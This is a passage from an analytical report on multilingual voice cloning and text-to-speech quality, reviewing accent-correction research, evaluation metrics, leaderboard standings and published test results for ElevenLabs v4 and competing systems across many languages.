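| Before retraining | 4.28 | 4.21 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Joined recordings, gap placed at random | 0.45 | 1.05 | 10.0% | 64.5% |
| Joined recordings, a gap in each half | 0.32 | 0.69 | 15.1% | 69.6% |
| Joined recordings, gap in the second half only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 42.1% | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from joining the recordings, although Li and colleagues stress where the gap goes. The gap's placement matters more for the voice. The version with the least accent changed the voice in more than 40% of clips, probably because it had learned from pairs in which the neighbouring audio belonged to someone else. The researchers recommend a gap in each half, which kept the voice and removed nearly all of the accent in about 70% of the French and Portuguese clips, up from 3%. The remaining 30% had an audible accent or a different voice. The test was small, with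 20 Spanish clips and 60 in French and Portuguese, and all the output was English.

Companies that can't retrain a model can try to correct its accent while it generates speech. In *Closed-Loop Dual-Reference Guidance for Accent Control in Cross-Lingual Voice Cloning*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used voice conversion software to make a recording of a native English speaker sound like the French speaker whose voice they wanted to clone. They then guided the TTS model with both this recording and a real one of the French speaker, giving one third of the weight to the converted recording and two thirds to the real one.

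They measured the accent with software that estimates which language a recording is in. For 20 French speakers, the average probability it gave to French fell from 9.3% to 2.5%, a drop of 73%. The same setting cut the probability of Spanish by 56% for 15 Spanish speakers.

Human listeners noticed less of a difference. In a blind preference test, seven native English speakers compared the new method with ordinary cloning on 60 pairs of clips. By majority vote, the new method had the more natural pronunciation in 17 pairs and ordinary cloning in 4, and the other 39 were ties. Zheng and colleagues used the same speakers for this test as for choosing the weights, which may have slightly favored the new method. The new method didn't seem to reduce likeness to the speaker, since neither method had a clear lead on that measure.

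The correction added a quarter of a second to generating a nine-word sentence. That delay doesn't matter for a film, but it could on a phone call.

Cho and Lee (2026) use a simpler method in *Accent Analogy Guidance*. They generate Korean and English speech in the same artificial voice and compare what the TTS model predicts when it clones from each. Because the voice is the same, the difference should be mostly accent. They subtract that difference when the model clones a real Korean speaker's voice to speak English.

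For 36 lines from Korean videos, dubbed with OmniVoice, the accent improved from 3.51 to 4.28 on a scale where 5 is native. A voice that didn't imitate anyone scored 4.33. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave most of these scores, after the researchers checked that its ratings broadly agreed with those of human experts. The voices lost some of their identity: software picked the right speaker out of 41 for 69% of the lines, down from 81%. The usual remedy, giving the original recording less weight, left only 4% identifiable when it reached a similar accent.

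Cho and Lee also asked twelve people to compare clips. The listeners judged the corrected voice more native in 85% of the cases where they had a preference, and the uncorrected one closer to the original speaker in 77%. Eleven of the twelve were native Korean speakers, so the test is weaker evidence of how the clips would sound to an English or American listener.

The method isn't equally useful everywhere. With Chinese speakers, the accent score rose only from 1.93 to 2.32, so the English still sounded clearly foreign. With X-Voice there was nothing to gain, because its accent barely depended on the language of the original recording. Cloning from a Korean recording instead of an English one lowered OmniVoice's score by 1.33 points on the same five-point scale, and X-Voice's by between 0 and 0.33. This fits what Xu and colleagues found about their language labels, and suggests that a developer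 who deals with accents during training may not need to correct them later.

Another approach gives the model separate descriptions of the speaker and the accent. *CrossAccent-TTS* (2026) trains the speaker description to carry as little accent as possible and lets users set the strength of the accent. In tests that included several Indian languages, less of the original accent came through, and the voices stayed about as recognisable as with a standard method.

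Some developers judge accents only indirectly, by how well speech recognition software understands the result. Hu and colleagues report an error rate of 4.82% for Chinese voices speaking Korean with Qwen3-TTS, against 14.4% with CosyVoice 3. For other language pairs, they treat lower error rates as a sign of less accent drift. A strong accent can cause recognition errors, but a mild one often doesn't, even if every native speaker notices it. Error rates also depend heavily on the test. For English voices speaking Korean, Hu and colleagues measured 5.14% with Qwen3-TTS, while Xu and colleagues measured 12.68% with different sentences and a different way of counting errors.

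Automatic scores for likeness to the speaker can be higher when the speech has a foreign accent. In Li and colleagues' study, the original model had both the strongest accent and the highest likeness scores. A company that chose a system by those scores alone could pick the one with the strongest accent.

Neither ElevenLabs nor outside researchers seem to have published accent ratings for v4. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) includes a comparison with Eleven v3 on cloned voices in 16 languages, but v3 is the previous model, and the test counts recognition errors. Staniszewski and Dabkowski promise a native accent in the same voice, which is plausible because Li and colleagues managed both in most of their clips. But nearly all the listening tests used English output, for which training data is plentiful. Whether a Polish voice can sound native in Yoruba is a much harder question. A test of this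 should cover a whole call, since drift may only become noticeable after the first few sentences.

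## How is speech quality measured across languages?

Only Yoruba speakers can judge whether a voice sounds native in Yoruba, and recruiting enough of them takes time and money. Researchers therefore rely heavily on software to score speech. Most of this software works best in English, and some of it works badly even in English.

### Counting errors in a transcript

The most common automatic test checks whether speech is intelligible. Speech recognition software transcribes the synthetic speech, and the researcher compares the transcript with the text the TTS model had to read. The word error rate is

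WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words in the original text.

Suppose an agent has to say "the bill for March is ninety zloty" and the transcript reads "the bill for the May is ninety". "May" is wrong, the second "the" is extra and "zloty" is missing. The original sentence has seven words, so the error rate is 3/7, or 43%. Because extra words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

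Word error rate gives every word the same weight, although "March" matters far more to a customer than "the". *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compared two speech recognisers on 300 English workplace recordings. Both had error rates near 10%, but one got 87% of details such as phone numbers and file paths right, while the other got 79%. A text-to-speech model could also have a low error rate and still misread amounts and dates.

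Words are also an awkward unit for comparing languages. Finnish expresses "from your electricity bill" in one word, "sähkölaskustasi", so one wrong letter makes the whole phrase wrong, while in English only one word of four would be wrong. Thai, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between words, so researchers first need software to split the text into words.

The character error rate avoids both problems by applying the same formula to characters. One wrong letter in "sähkölaskustasi" is an error of 1/15, or about 7%. Character error rates are usually lower than word error rates for the same speech. Zhu and colleagues reported character error rates under 5% for many of OmniVoice's small languages, and the word error rates would probably be higher.

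Both rates miss some mistakes that a listener would hear. A recogniser uses context to guess unclear words, so it may write "March" correctly even if the vowel was wrong. And if a transcript leaves out Yoruba's tone marks, it can't show whether the voice said "husband" or "vehicle".

### What an error rate of 18% means

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 18% of the words wrong when a TTS model reads a set of sentences aloud, and 15% wrong when native speakers read the same sentences. The errors on native speech may occur because the recogniser's training data lacked the local place names. Even perfect synthetic speech would probably have an error rate of around 15%, so the TTS model accounts for only about 3 percentage points.

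In a language where the recogniser makes 4% errors on human speech, a score of 18% on generated speech would be 14 points higher, which suggests much worse speech. The 18% alone doesn't show this, because the score could also be 18% in a language where the recogniser makes many errors on human speech.

With 1,000 words in each set of recordings, chance can move the gap between human and synthetic speech by about 3 points either way, so the two could be equally intelligible. With 10,000 words, the margin shrinks to about 1 point. The true margins are somewhat wider, since errors tend to cluster in the same sentences.

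Comparing synthetic speech with human recordings doesn't make the test reliable if the recogniser is weak in the language. Suppose the recogniser gets half of all words wrong however well they are spoken, and the TTS model garbles one word in ten. The recogniser would have got about half of the garbled words wrong anyway, so the gap in error rates is about 5 percentage points instead of 10. Human and synthetic speech may therefore get similar scores only because the recogniser is too inaccurate to show the difference.

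Small languages have few public recordings, and if developers trained the recogniser and the TTS model on the same ones, both may have learned the same mistakes.

*OpenBibleTTS* (Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) compared human recordings of the Bible with five TTS systems in 37 languages. For ten of the languages, three native speakers also rated clips from 1 to 5. The table shows three of those ten. Each cell gives the score for the human recordings first, then the score for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS. UTMOSv2 is software that predicts how listeners would rate a clip.

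| Language | Word error rate (human / Gemini) | UTMOSv2 score (human / Gemini) | Listeners' rating (human / Gemini) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haitian Creole | 50.5% / 15.1% | 3.22 / 3.36 | 2.70 / 4.82 |
| Shona | 16.6% / 11.8% | 2.65 / 3.37 | 4.26 / 2.92 |
| Yoruba | 6.6% / 31.9% | 3.17 / 3.36 | 3.94 / 2.36 |

The listeners heard encyclopaedia and conversational sentences as well as Bible verses, so the columns don't cover exactly the same clips, but the disagreements between them are too large to ignore. In Yoruba, Gemini's word error rate clearly indicated a problem, but its UTMOSv2 score did not. In Shona, Gemini scored better than the human recordings on both automatic measures, yet the listeners much preferred the human recordings. Synthetic speech is often cleaner and more regular than a person's, which can make it easier to transcribe without making it sound better.

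Haitian Creole has a different problem, which is probably the human recordings themselves. Guzmán and colleagues attribute high error rates on human recordings to languages that are hard to recognise, but that can't be the main reason here, since the recogniser transcribed Gemini's reading of the same text fairly well. The researchers had no timing data for the human recordings and used software to cut them into verses, so some clips may not match their text. Listeners also rated the recordings poorly. Someone should listen to human recordings before they are used as a baseline.

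### Speaker similarity

To test voice cloning, researchers use a speaker encoder to turn the original recording and the cloned speech into two lists of numbers, a and b. They then compute

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if the two lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The score largely ignores the words, so a clone that reads out the wrong bill in the right voice can do well. An encoder may also treat an accent as part of the voice, as Li and colleagues' results suggested.

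### Asking listeners

*PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) calls listener ratings the most reliable measure of speech quality, but notes that they take a lot of work and require native speakers. Listeners typically rate each clip from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average is the mean opinion score (MOS).

People use this scale differently. In *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025), British and American listeners gave real English speech an average of 3.70. The Hindi speakers who rated clips for Guzmán and colleagues gave human recordings 3.10 and Gemini 4.83. A score of 4 could therefore be excellent in one study and mediocre in another, so it is hard to interpret without the same listeners' score for human speech.

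Accent can also affect naturalness ratings, which is a problem when a voice is meant to keep its accent. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) found that both listeners and rating software were sensitive to accent.

In a blind preference test, listeners hear two recordings without knowing which system made them and choose the better one, so they don't have to agree on what a 4 means. With more than two systems, researchers can convert the choices into ratings using the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each system a rating R and assumes that system A beats system B with probability

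P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Software then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, using the same scale as Elo ratings in chess. A system rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their comparisons, and one rated 200 points above should win 76%.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar et al., 2026) reports an unusually large test of this kind, in which more than 1,900 native speakers made over 120,000 comparisons between seven systems in ten Indian languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,129 points, and Eleven v3 tied for second with 1,056. That gap means listeners should prefer Gemini to Eleven v3 about 60% of the time.

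The researchers also tested how many raters and sentences were needed. With five to seven systems, the ranking became stable at 100 to 200 raters and about 1,000 sentences spread across the languages, though small differences in score remained uncertain. A company choosing between two systems in one language needs less data. With 200 independent votes, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, small enough to detect a 60% preference but not a 55% one.

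A system can win a preference test without being good. Guzmán and colleagues' listeners rated the best of the five systems in Yoruba only 2.93, a full point below the human recordings, but it would probably have won a preference test against the other four. Anand and colleagues partly avoided this problem by letting raters answer "both bad".

Listeners may also value different qualities than a company needs. In the Indian test, expressiveness and intelligibility best predicted which clip people chose overall. An audiobook publisher would probably want the same qualities, but a bank reading out account numbers may care more about accuracy than expressiveness.

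### Software that predicts ratings

Listening tests are slow, so developers have trained neural networks to predict their results. One of the most popular is UTMOS, which was trained on English clips that people had rated. It estimates the score that listeners would give a new clip.

Minixhofer and colleagues' TTSDS2 doesn't learn from ratings. It compares a collection of synthetic clips with a collection of real ones on features such as pitch, speaking rate and voice. The score for each feature is

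score = 100 × W_noise / (W_real + W_noise)

where W_real is the distance between the synthetic and the real speech, and W_noise is the distance between the synthetic speech and the closest of several kinds of noise. Speech that is three times as far from noise as from real speech scores 75. The final result is an average over all the features, grouped by type.

To test the measures, Minixhofer and colleagues had 200 native English speakers rate 20 systems on four kinds of speech. The table shows how well each measure's ranking of the systems matched the listeners' ranking for naturalness. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. For word error rate, where lower is better, perfect agreement would be −1.

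| Measure | Clean audiobooks | Noisy audiobooks | YouTube speech | Children's speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTSDS2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Speaker similarity (X-Vector) | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| UTMOS | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Word error rate | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.28 | −0.45 |

Within English, UTMOS was moderately useful for audiobooks and useless for YouTube and children's speech. *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* (2025) similarly found that UTMOS did much worse on a dataset its developers hadn't trained it on. Speaker similarity did surprisingly well for a measure that isn't meant to capture naturalness. TTSDS2 was the most consistent, although its developers ran the test.

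There is less evidence for other languages, and it is mostly discouraging. *Layer-wise Analysis for Quality of Multilingual Synthesized Speech* (2025) tested UTMOS and two other predictors. Each matched listeners' judgments well in some cases, but none did so consistently across languages. In the ten languages Guzmán and colleagues studied, UTMOSv2 correlated strongly with listeners' judgments in three, and word error rate did in seven. Those counts are rough because each correlation comes from only six points (five systems and the human recordings). But UTMOSv2 ranked Gemini above the other systems and the human recordings in all ten languages, while listeners did so in only six.

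Predictors seem particularly weak at judging pitch. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) cites evidence that they respond only weakly to prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, and that finding accent errors in synthetic Japanese still requires human listeners. In Japanese, pitch distinguishes "hashi" (chopsticks) from "hashi" (bridge). Yoruba and Igbo rely on pitch much more to tell words apart, so a predictor could easily miss the most important errors in those languages.

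Training a predictor on more languages is an obvious remedy. Google researchers did this with SQuId, training it on over a million ratings and testing it in 65 locales (languages as spoken in particular places). But the training needs ratings from native speakers, which are hardest to collect in the languages where a predictor would be most useful.

Minixhofer and colleagues extended TTSDS2 to 14 languages without new listening tests. As a check, they used it to compare real recordings in different languages. Recordings tended to score as more similar when linguists consider their languages similar, with a moderate correlation of 0.51 in absolute value. This suggests that TTSDS2 picks up real features of the languages, but not that native listeners would agree with how it ranks voices.

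*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends choosing a predictor whose training data resembles the speech being tested, but such a predictor may not exist for Kamba or Wolof.

### Eleven v4's published results

At launch, Staniszewski and Dabkowski gave two results for v4's quality. It ranked first at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and about 75% of listeners in ElevenLabs' own blind tests preferred it to competing models. That share ranged from 65% to 81%, depending on the competing model.

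Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes two rankings. Both use blind comparisons between pairs of clips to calculate Bradley-Terry ratings, and most of the votes come from paid native speakers.

| | Provider Voice Arena | Controlled Voice Arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voices | Each developer's own ready-made voices | The same recordings, cloned by every system |
| Languages | English, with American and British accents | English, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Japanese, Hindi, Mandarin, Arabic and Vietnamese |
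| Reference recordings or voices | Up to eight per system | Eight in English, two in each other language |

The controlled ranking compares the underlying models more fairly, because a system can't win just by having a more pleasant voice. Both rankings include customer service lines and strings of letters and numbers in their texts, which makes them useful to companies that want a phone agent.

But even the controlled ranking leaves out 85 of v4's 95 languages, including all 21 new ones. Native speakers recorded the reference voices for each language, so the ranking doesn't show whether a Polish voice can speak Hindi without an accent. Listeners also have to choose one clip even if both are bad. Artificial Analysis separately tests whether models pronounce dates, codes and brand names correctly, but only with English text and one American voice.

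First place can change quickly. On 4 June, Realtime TTS 1.5 Max led Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* and Eleven v3 was third with 1176 points. By 2 August, Speechify's Simba 3.2 was first and v3 was tenth, although v3 had lost only three points. Several of the models above it were new. The top two models in August were two points apart, each with a margin of error of 16, so their order was weak evidence of which was better.

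v4 did not hold first place in the provider ranking at the end of November. On 29 November, Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* had Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus in the lead with 1349 points. 华尔街见闻's *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*, a Chinese financial news item, reported that Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS had also taken first place in the controlled ranking, with 1177 points. The two scores aren't comparable, since Artificial Analysis calculates each ranking separately. v4 may still be close to the top, but a buyer in December shouldn't treat the launch claim as current.

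ElevenLabs' preference results imply a large lead. On the Bradley-Terry scale, winning 65% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of 108 points, 75% to 191 and 81% to 252. In August, the top ten in the provider ranking spanned 56 points. A jump of that size is possible, because November's leader scored 120 points more than August's if the scale stayed the same. But a developer that runs its own test chooses the texts and the opponents. Emotional lines would favour v4, which ElevenLabs designed for expression, and the result might be closer for neutral text such as an electricity bill.

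The 75% figure also doesn't show how v4 did in any particular language. If all the clips were in English, it provides no direct evidence about the other 94. If the clips were split evenly among 20 languages, v4 could have won 77% of the comparisons in 19 of them and only 37% in the other, and the average would still be 75%.

Good results in well-tested languages are still some evidence about the rest, because the same model produces speech in all 95. Cleaner sound and better pacing may carry over from English to Yoruba, but correct pronunciation and tone are less likely to. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in nine of the ten Indian languages, but listeners in Guzmán and colleagues' study rated its Yoruba only 2.36 out of 5.

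ElevenLabs (2026) describes its models as speaking "at a human level" in over 90 languages, but for most of these languages there seems to be no public listening test of v4 that could confirm this. Hugging Face's multilingual *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026), launched two days after v4, focuses on open-source models, and v4 isn't one. Anand and colleagues have published their test sentences and votes, so other researchers could repeat the Indian test with v4, including for Odia, one of the 21 new languages.

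## How well does quality hold in lower-resource languages?

Published tests of Eleven v4 seem to cover only 24 of its 95 languages. In 22 of them, speech recognition software got less than 4% of the words or characters wrong, which is a good result. But Cantonese seems to be the only one of the 21 new languages tested, and its score is hard to interpret. There seem to be no results by language for v4 Turbo.

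The evidence on the other 71 languages is indirect, because it comes from older ElevenLabs models and other developers' systems. Much of it is about intelligibility, which is only part of what callers care about.

### Tests of v4

Most of the results by language come from a competitor, Fish Audio, which ran v4 on a public test set with 100 sentences in each of 24 languages, using cloned voices. The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (October 2026) compares v4 with the company's own new model, Drama 3, and five other systems.

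v4 had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, in nine languages, including Arabic, Greek and Vietnamese. It beat Drama 3 in 14 languages and lost to it in nine. Fish Audio copied the figures for three of the other systems from papers that used their own scoring, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The v4 figures themselves are probably fair, since Fish Audio had no reason to flatter a rival.

v4's two highest error rates were 5.8% for Hindi and 19.7% for Cantonese. The Cantonese figure looks terrible, but the other systems scored between 18% and 40%, and the recogniser is probably to blame for much of this. Zhu and colleagues measured 17.7% for OmniVoice in Cantonese on the same test, and only 2.3% when they switched to a different recogniser. v4's Cantonese may therefore be quite good. To find out, someone would have to repeat the test with the better recogniser or ask listeners in Hong Kong.

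The test is weak evidence about low-resource languages because it includes hardly any. Of the 24 languages tested, Finnish has the fewest speakers, and ElevenLabs has supported it since 2023.

Two other companies have tested v4 against their own systems. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) tested it in English, German, Spanish and Chinese, which are among the world's best-resourced languages. v4 had the lowest error rate of five systems, at 2.1% when cloning speakers from clean recordings and 3.0% when using everyday ones.

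In *HeyGen Voice* (2026), human listeners were evenly split on whether v4 or HeyGen's own voice cloning sounded more natural. On accent, 56% of those with a preference chose HeyGen over v4, a difference that could be due to chance, while 75% chose v4 over Cartesia's Sonic 3.6. These are overall results, not scores for particular languages.

### Older results for Multilingual v2

*MiniMax-Speech* introduced the same 24-language test set in May 2025 and used it to test Multilingual v2, then one of ElevenLabs' main models. The results are now out of date, but they show how much can change when a developer adds a language. Three of the 24 languages weren't on Multilingual v2's list of supported languages.

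| Language | On Multilingual v2's list | Multilingual v2, May 2025 | Eleven v4, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thai | No | 73.9% | 3.1% (characters) |
| Vietnamese | No | 73.4% | 0.6% (characters) |
| Cantonese | No | 51.5% | 19.7% (characters) |
| Mandarin Chinese | Yes | 16.0% | 0.7% (characters) |
| Japanese | Yes | 10.6% | 3.7% (characters) |
| French | Yes | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Finnish | Yes | 3.0% | 2.4% |
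| English | Yes | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Romanian | Yes | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Polish | Yes | 0.8% | 0.8% |

MiniMax and Fish Audio did their scoring separately, and Fish Audio counted characters instead of words in some languages, so small differences mean little. The drops in Thai and Vietnamese are far too large to come from differences in scoring. MiniMax's own model scored 2.7% and 0.9% in those languages in the 2025 test, so the recogniser could handle both. Multilingual v2 couldn't speak either language, and ElevenLabs hadn't said it could.

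The results for Mandarin and Japanese are more awkward for ElevenLabs, because it did list both. Neither language lacks recordings, so their writing systems are a likelier cause. A Chinese character indicates its pronunciation much less clearly than a Polish letter does, and many characters in Japanese have several readings. Multilingual v2 had error rates below 6% in the other 19 listed languages. At least for this model, the number of speakers was a poor predictor of which languages would have high error rates.

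In languages such as Polish and Romanian, Eleven v4 and the older Multilingual v2 have almost the same error rate. Both are so intelligible that the test can't detect further progress. If v4's Polish is better, the improvement must be in rhythm, accent or expression, which only listeners could confirm.

### Other systems in 35 languages

Clark and colleagues also tested more than ten systems, though not v4, in 35 languages, using sentences from a cleaned-up version of FLEURS, the public test collection. The table shows word error rates for four of the systems and for people reading the same kind of sentences.

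| Language | Human readers | ZONOS2 | OmniVoice | Fish Audio S2 Pro | Fish Audio Drama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.3% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Polish | 4.5% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| Romanian | 6.9% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 20.0% | 6.5% |
| Greek | 16.7% | 11.1% | 8.1% | 19.1% | 13.3% |
| Hebrew | 29.0% | 11.8% | 33.4% | 55.7% | 17.3% |

All four systems are about equally intelligible in English. In Hebrew, their error rates range from 12% to 56%. Human readers had an error rate of 29%, which suggests that the recogniser has trouble with Hebrew or that some of the recordings are poor, but S2 Pro did much worse than they did. Persian looks similar, with error rates of 28.5% for human readers, 25.0% for ZONOS2 and 19.8% for Drama 3.

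S2 Pro's average error rate across all 35 languages was 11%, close to the 9.7% for human readers, but the recogniser got most of its Hebrew wrong. The average would therefore mislead a company choosing a model for a Hebrew-speaking agent.

The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes the same pattern on the 24-language test. dots.tts had competitive error rates in most languages, but high error rates in a few raised its average. The cloned voices still resembled the right speakers in those few languages, so the developers suspect the text side of the model, whose vocabulary of word pieces covers them poorly. If they are right, more recordings alone might not fix the problem.

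### What native listeners hear

The most useful study for judging ElevenLabs in a less common language is *NepTTS-Bench* (Thapa, Ghimire and Pathak, 2026), which covers Nepali, a language listed for Eleven v3 but not for Multilingual v2. In the study, 180 native speakers gave almost 7,000 ratings, scoring recordings on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. The table shows six of the ten synthetic voices and both kinds of human speech.

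| Speech | Average rating | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural human speech | 3.95 | 3.79–4.15 |
| Human reading aloud | 3.64 | 3.44–3.82 |
| TingTing (Asmita voice) | 3.55 | 3.27–3.88 |
| Piper | 3.50 | 3.31–3.69 |
| Eleven v3 | 3.47 | 3.28–3.66 |
| Gemini Flash, default text input | 3.34 | 3.15–3.53 |
| Gemini Flash, adjusted input | 3.25 | 2.90–3.68 |
| gTTS | 2.60 | 2.38–2.83 |

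This is a decent result for v3. Listeners rated it only slightly below a person reading aloud, but about half a point below natural speech. Piper, a free system that can run on a user's own computer, scored 0.03 points higher, a gap far too small to support the preference for Piper that Thapa and colleagues stress. The ratings do show that gTTS is worse than the rest.

The study also tested SCOREQ, software that estimates audio quality. SCOREQ ranked v3 first and Piper eighth of nine, so a company relying on it would think v3 had a clear lead in Nepali.

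Thapa and colleagues attribute the difference to Hindi. Hindi and Nepali share a script, Hindi has far more recordings, and systems without enough Nepali training tend to pronounce Nepali the Hindi way. For example, the script doesn't show which short vowels are silent, and Hindi drops many that Nepali keeps. The Nepali word "गएर" (having gone) is pronounced "gaera", but a model that follows Hindi pronunciation may say "gaer".

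The explanation is plausible, but the study's own ratings don't clearly support it. Gemini often had a Hindi accent with the default text input, yet it scored slightly higher than with the adjusted input. The listeners also agreed only weakly, at 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some people may be much more bothered than others by a Hindi accent in a voice that is supposed to be Nepali.

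v3 also did well in Anand and colleagues' much larger test of Indian languages. Together, the two studies suggest that v3 was competitive in South Asia. They don't show that it was as good as a native speaker.

For Arabic, *Habibi* (2026) compared an early version of v3 with an open model in the formal standard language and six regional varieties, from Morocco to the United Arab Emirates. The open model matched or beat v3 on most measures, and its clearest advantage was in sounding like the original speaker. v3 had an advantage in naturalness, which the researchers expected because ElevenLabs had tuned those voices on more than half an hour of speech each, while the open model had only a short sample. The researchers built the open model, so the comparison isn't neutral, but it suggests that a specialist model can compete with ElevenLabs in dialects.

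*The Thiomi Dataset* (2026) covers three of the African languages new in v4. Its developers trained a separate small model for each of ten languages and had five native speakers per language rate 50 clips. Kamba scored 3.84 out of 5, Wolof 3.65 and Fulani 3.58. Swahili scored highest, at 4.12, and Kipsigis, a Kenyan language that v4 doesn't support, scored lowest, at 3.38. With so few raters, differences of a tenth of a point don't mean much. But the results show a small model can produce acceptable Kamba, so a company that needs only one such language has alternatives to v4.

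The most worrying results are still those of Guzmán and colleagues, whose listeners rated Gemini's Yoruba and Shona far below human recordings. Google may not have intended the model for these languages, whereas ElevenLabs lists both. But Gemini beat Eleven v3 in the Indian test, so a model that is strong in general can still be poor in Yoruba.

In South-East Asia, Vietnamese shows how widely systems can differ within one language. In *MixiSpeech* (2026), 22 listeners rated eight clips from each system. The best two systems averaged over 4.6 out of 5. A Vietnamese version of F5-TTS trained on 1,000 hours of speech got 3.00 overall and 2.15 for intelligibility. A version trained on 200 hours got 2.78 overall, so five times as much speech seems to have helped only a little. v4's error rate of 0.6% suggests it is much better than these two versions, though nobody has had the same listeners rate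 all three.

Single-language models aren't always a good fallback for languages that a multilingual model doesn't cover. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) used the multilingual model XTTS for 15 languages and single-language models for Persian and Greek, which XTTS didn't support. Native speakers rated XTTS 3.3 for naturalness on average, compared with 2.25 for the single-language models. The 2.25 average is based on only two languages, with 20 clips in each.

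### Typical errors

Wrong tone is among the most serious mistakes in Thai, as it is in Yoruba. The Thai words "ใกล้" (near) and "ไกล" (far) differ in speech only in their tone. If an agent tells a customer that a nearby branch is far away, the rest of the sentence may not reveal the mistake. Thai spelling at least shows the tone, so a well-trained model can read it.

Many other languages leave essential sounds out of their ordinary spelling, and the model has to guess them from context. The ambiguous words are often common ones:

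| Language | Written form | Possible readings | Missing from the spelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | كتب | "kataba" (he wrote), "kutub" (books) | Short vowels |
| Hebrew | ספר | "sefer" (book), "sapar" (barber) | Most vowels |
| Amharic | አለ | "alä" (he said), "allä" (there is) | Double consonants |
| Igbo | akwa | cry, cloth, egg, bed | Tone |

Yoruba has the same problem when people type without tone marks. A developer could have the language model add the tone marks or vowels before the text reaches the speech model, but then the language model has to get them right.

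Transcripts usually leave out the same vowels as the written text, so v4's 0.7% error rate in Arabic doesn't show that it used the right ones. For the same reason, wrong vowels probably explain only part of S2 Pro's 56% error rate in Hebrew. It must also have got many consonants wrong or dropped whole words.

Text normalisation, the step that turns numbers and abbreviations into words, can cause errors that sound fluent. Swahili speakers count the hours from about sunrise, so 8:00 in the morning is "saa mbili" (hour two). A model that converts the figure literally will produce "saa nane" (hour eight), which means two o'clock, so a customer with an 8:00 appointment would arrive six hours late.

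In Polish, the difficulty is grammar. "Do 5 marca" (by 5 March) should be read as "do piątego marca", with the number as the ordinal "fifth" in the case that "do" requires. A model that reads it as "do pięć marca" will still be understood, but it will sound like a machine. Developers can avoid such errors by having the language model spell out dates and times, provided its output follows the local convention.

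Names are difficult even in well-resourced languages. The Japanese surname "東海林" can be read as "Shōji" or "Tōkairin", and only the customer knows which is hers. Training on more recordings can't solve this, so the company has to store the reading and pass it to the speech model. *SpeechSplice* (2026) presents a way to control pronunciation in such cases and reports a test that asked Japanese and Chinese listeners whether they heard the intended reading of a name.

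Foreign names in lower-resource languages cause a similar problem. A Zulu sentence may contain an English street name, an Afrikaans surname and a Korean brand name. People in Durban pronounce all three in established ways, but if a model's training data includes only a little Zulu news, it may not contain those pronunciations.

Speakers who code-switch mix languages within a sentence or even a word. A Filipino agent might say "Na-cancel na po ang order n'yo" (your order has been cancelled), which attaches a Tagalog prefix to an English verb. The sentence sounds wrong if the model switches to an American accent for "cancel" and "order", and it may also sound odd if the model reads them as pure Tagalog.

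*CoSE-E* (2026) is a collection of mixed-language speech for testing business software. It used Multilingual v2 to generate the audio, or v3 for Chinese, and had bilingual speakers check each recording. The checkers rejected a recording if the switches between languages sounded unnatural or if a single letter or number was missing or garbled. The older ElevenLabs models could therefore produce usable mixed speech, at least when developers could discard the failures, which a voice agent can't do on a live call.

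Formality depends mostly on the words, which the language model chooses, but the voice has to match them. Thai speakers end polite sentences with "khrap" if they are men and "kha" if they are women. If a company gives its agent a female voice and the language model keeps writing "khrap", callers will notice at once. Tone of voice matters too. Staniszewski and Dabkowski point out that people address an elderly stranger differently in Japan and in Italy, and say that v4 captures such differences better than earlier models. There seems to be no published test of that claim.

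### Fast progress or a long tail?

Small languages may be catching up quickly because each new generation of models learns more from the languages it already handles. The two Fish Audio models support this. Drama 3 covers about the same 80 languages as S2, which Fish Audio described seven months earlier, but it cut the average error rate in Clark and colleagues' 35 languages from 11.0% to 5.6%. The error rate for English hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from languages where S2 Pro was weak. Drama 3 is also much larger and may have had better data, so transfer between languages is only part of the explanation.

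Clark and colleagues found clearer evidence of transfer in their own model, ZONOS3-Mini. Its final round of training used about 5,000 utterances in English, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese, and rewarded clear speech and likeness to the speaker. On everyday recordings in 20 languages, the average error rate fell from 7.5% to 4.8%. If only the four training languages had improved, each would have had to improve by almost 14 percentage points, which is very unlikely, so other languages must have improved too. Part of the training targeted recordings that stopped early or ran on far too long. Training in English can reduce those failures in Turkish as well, but it can't teach a model Yoruba tone.

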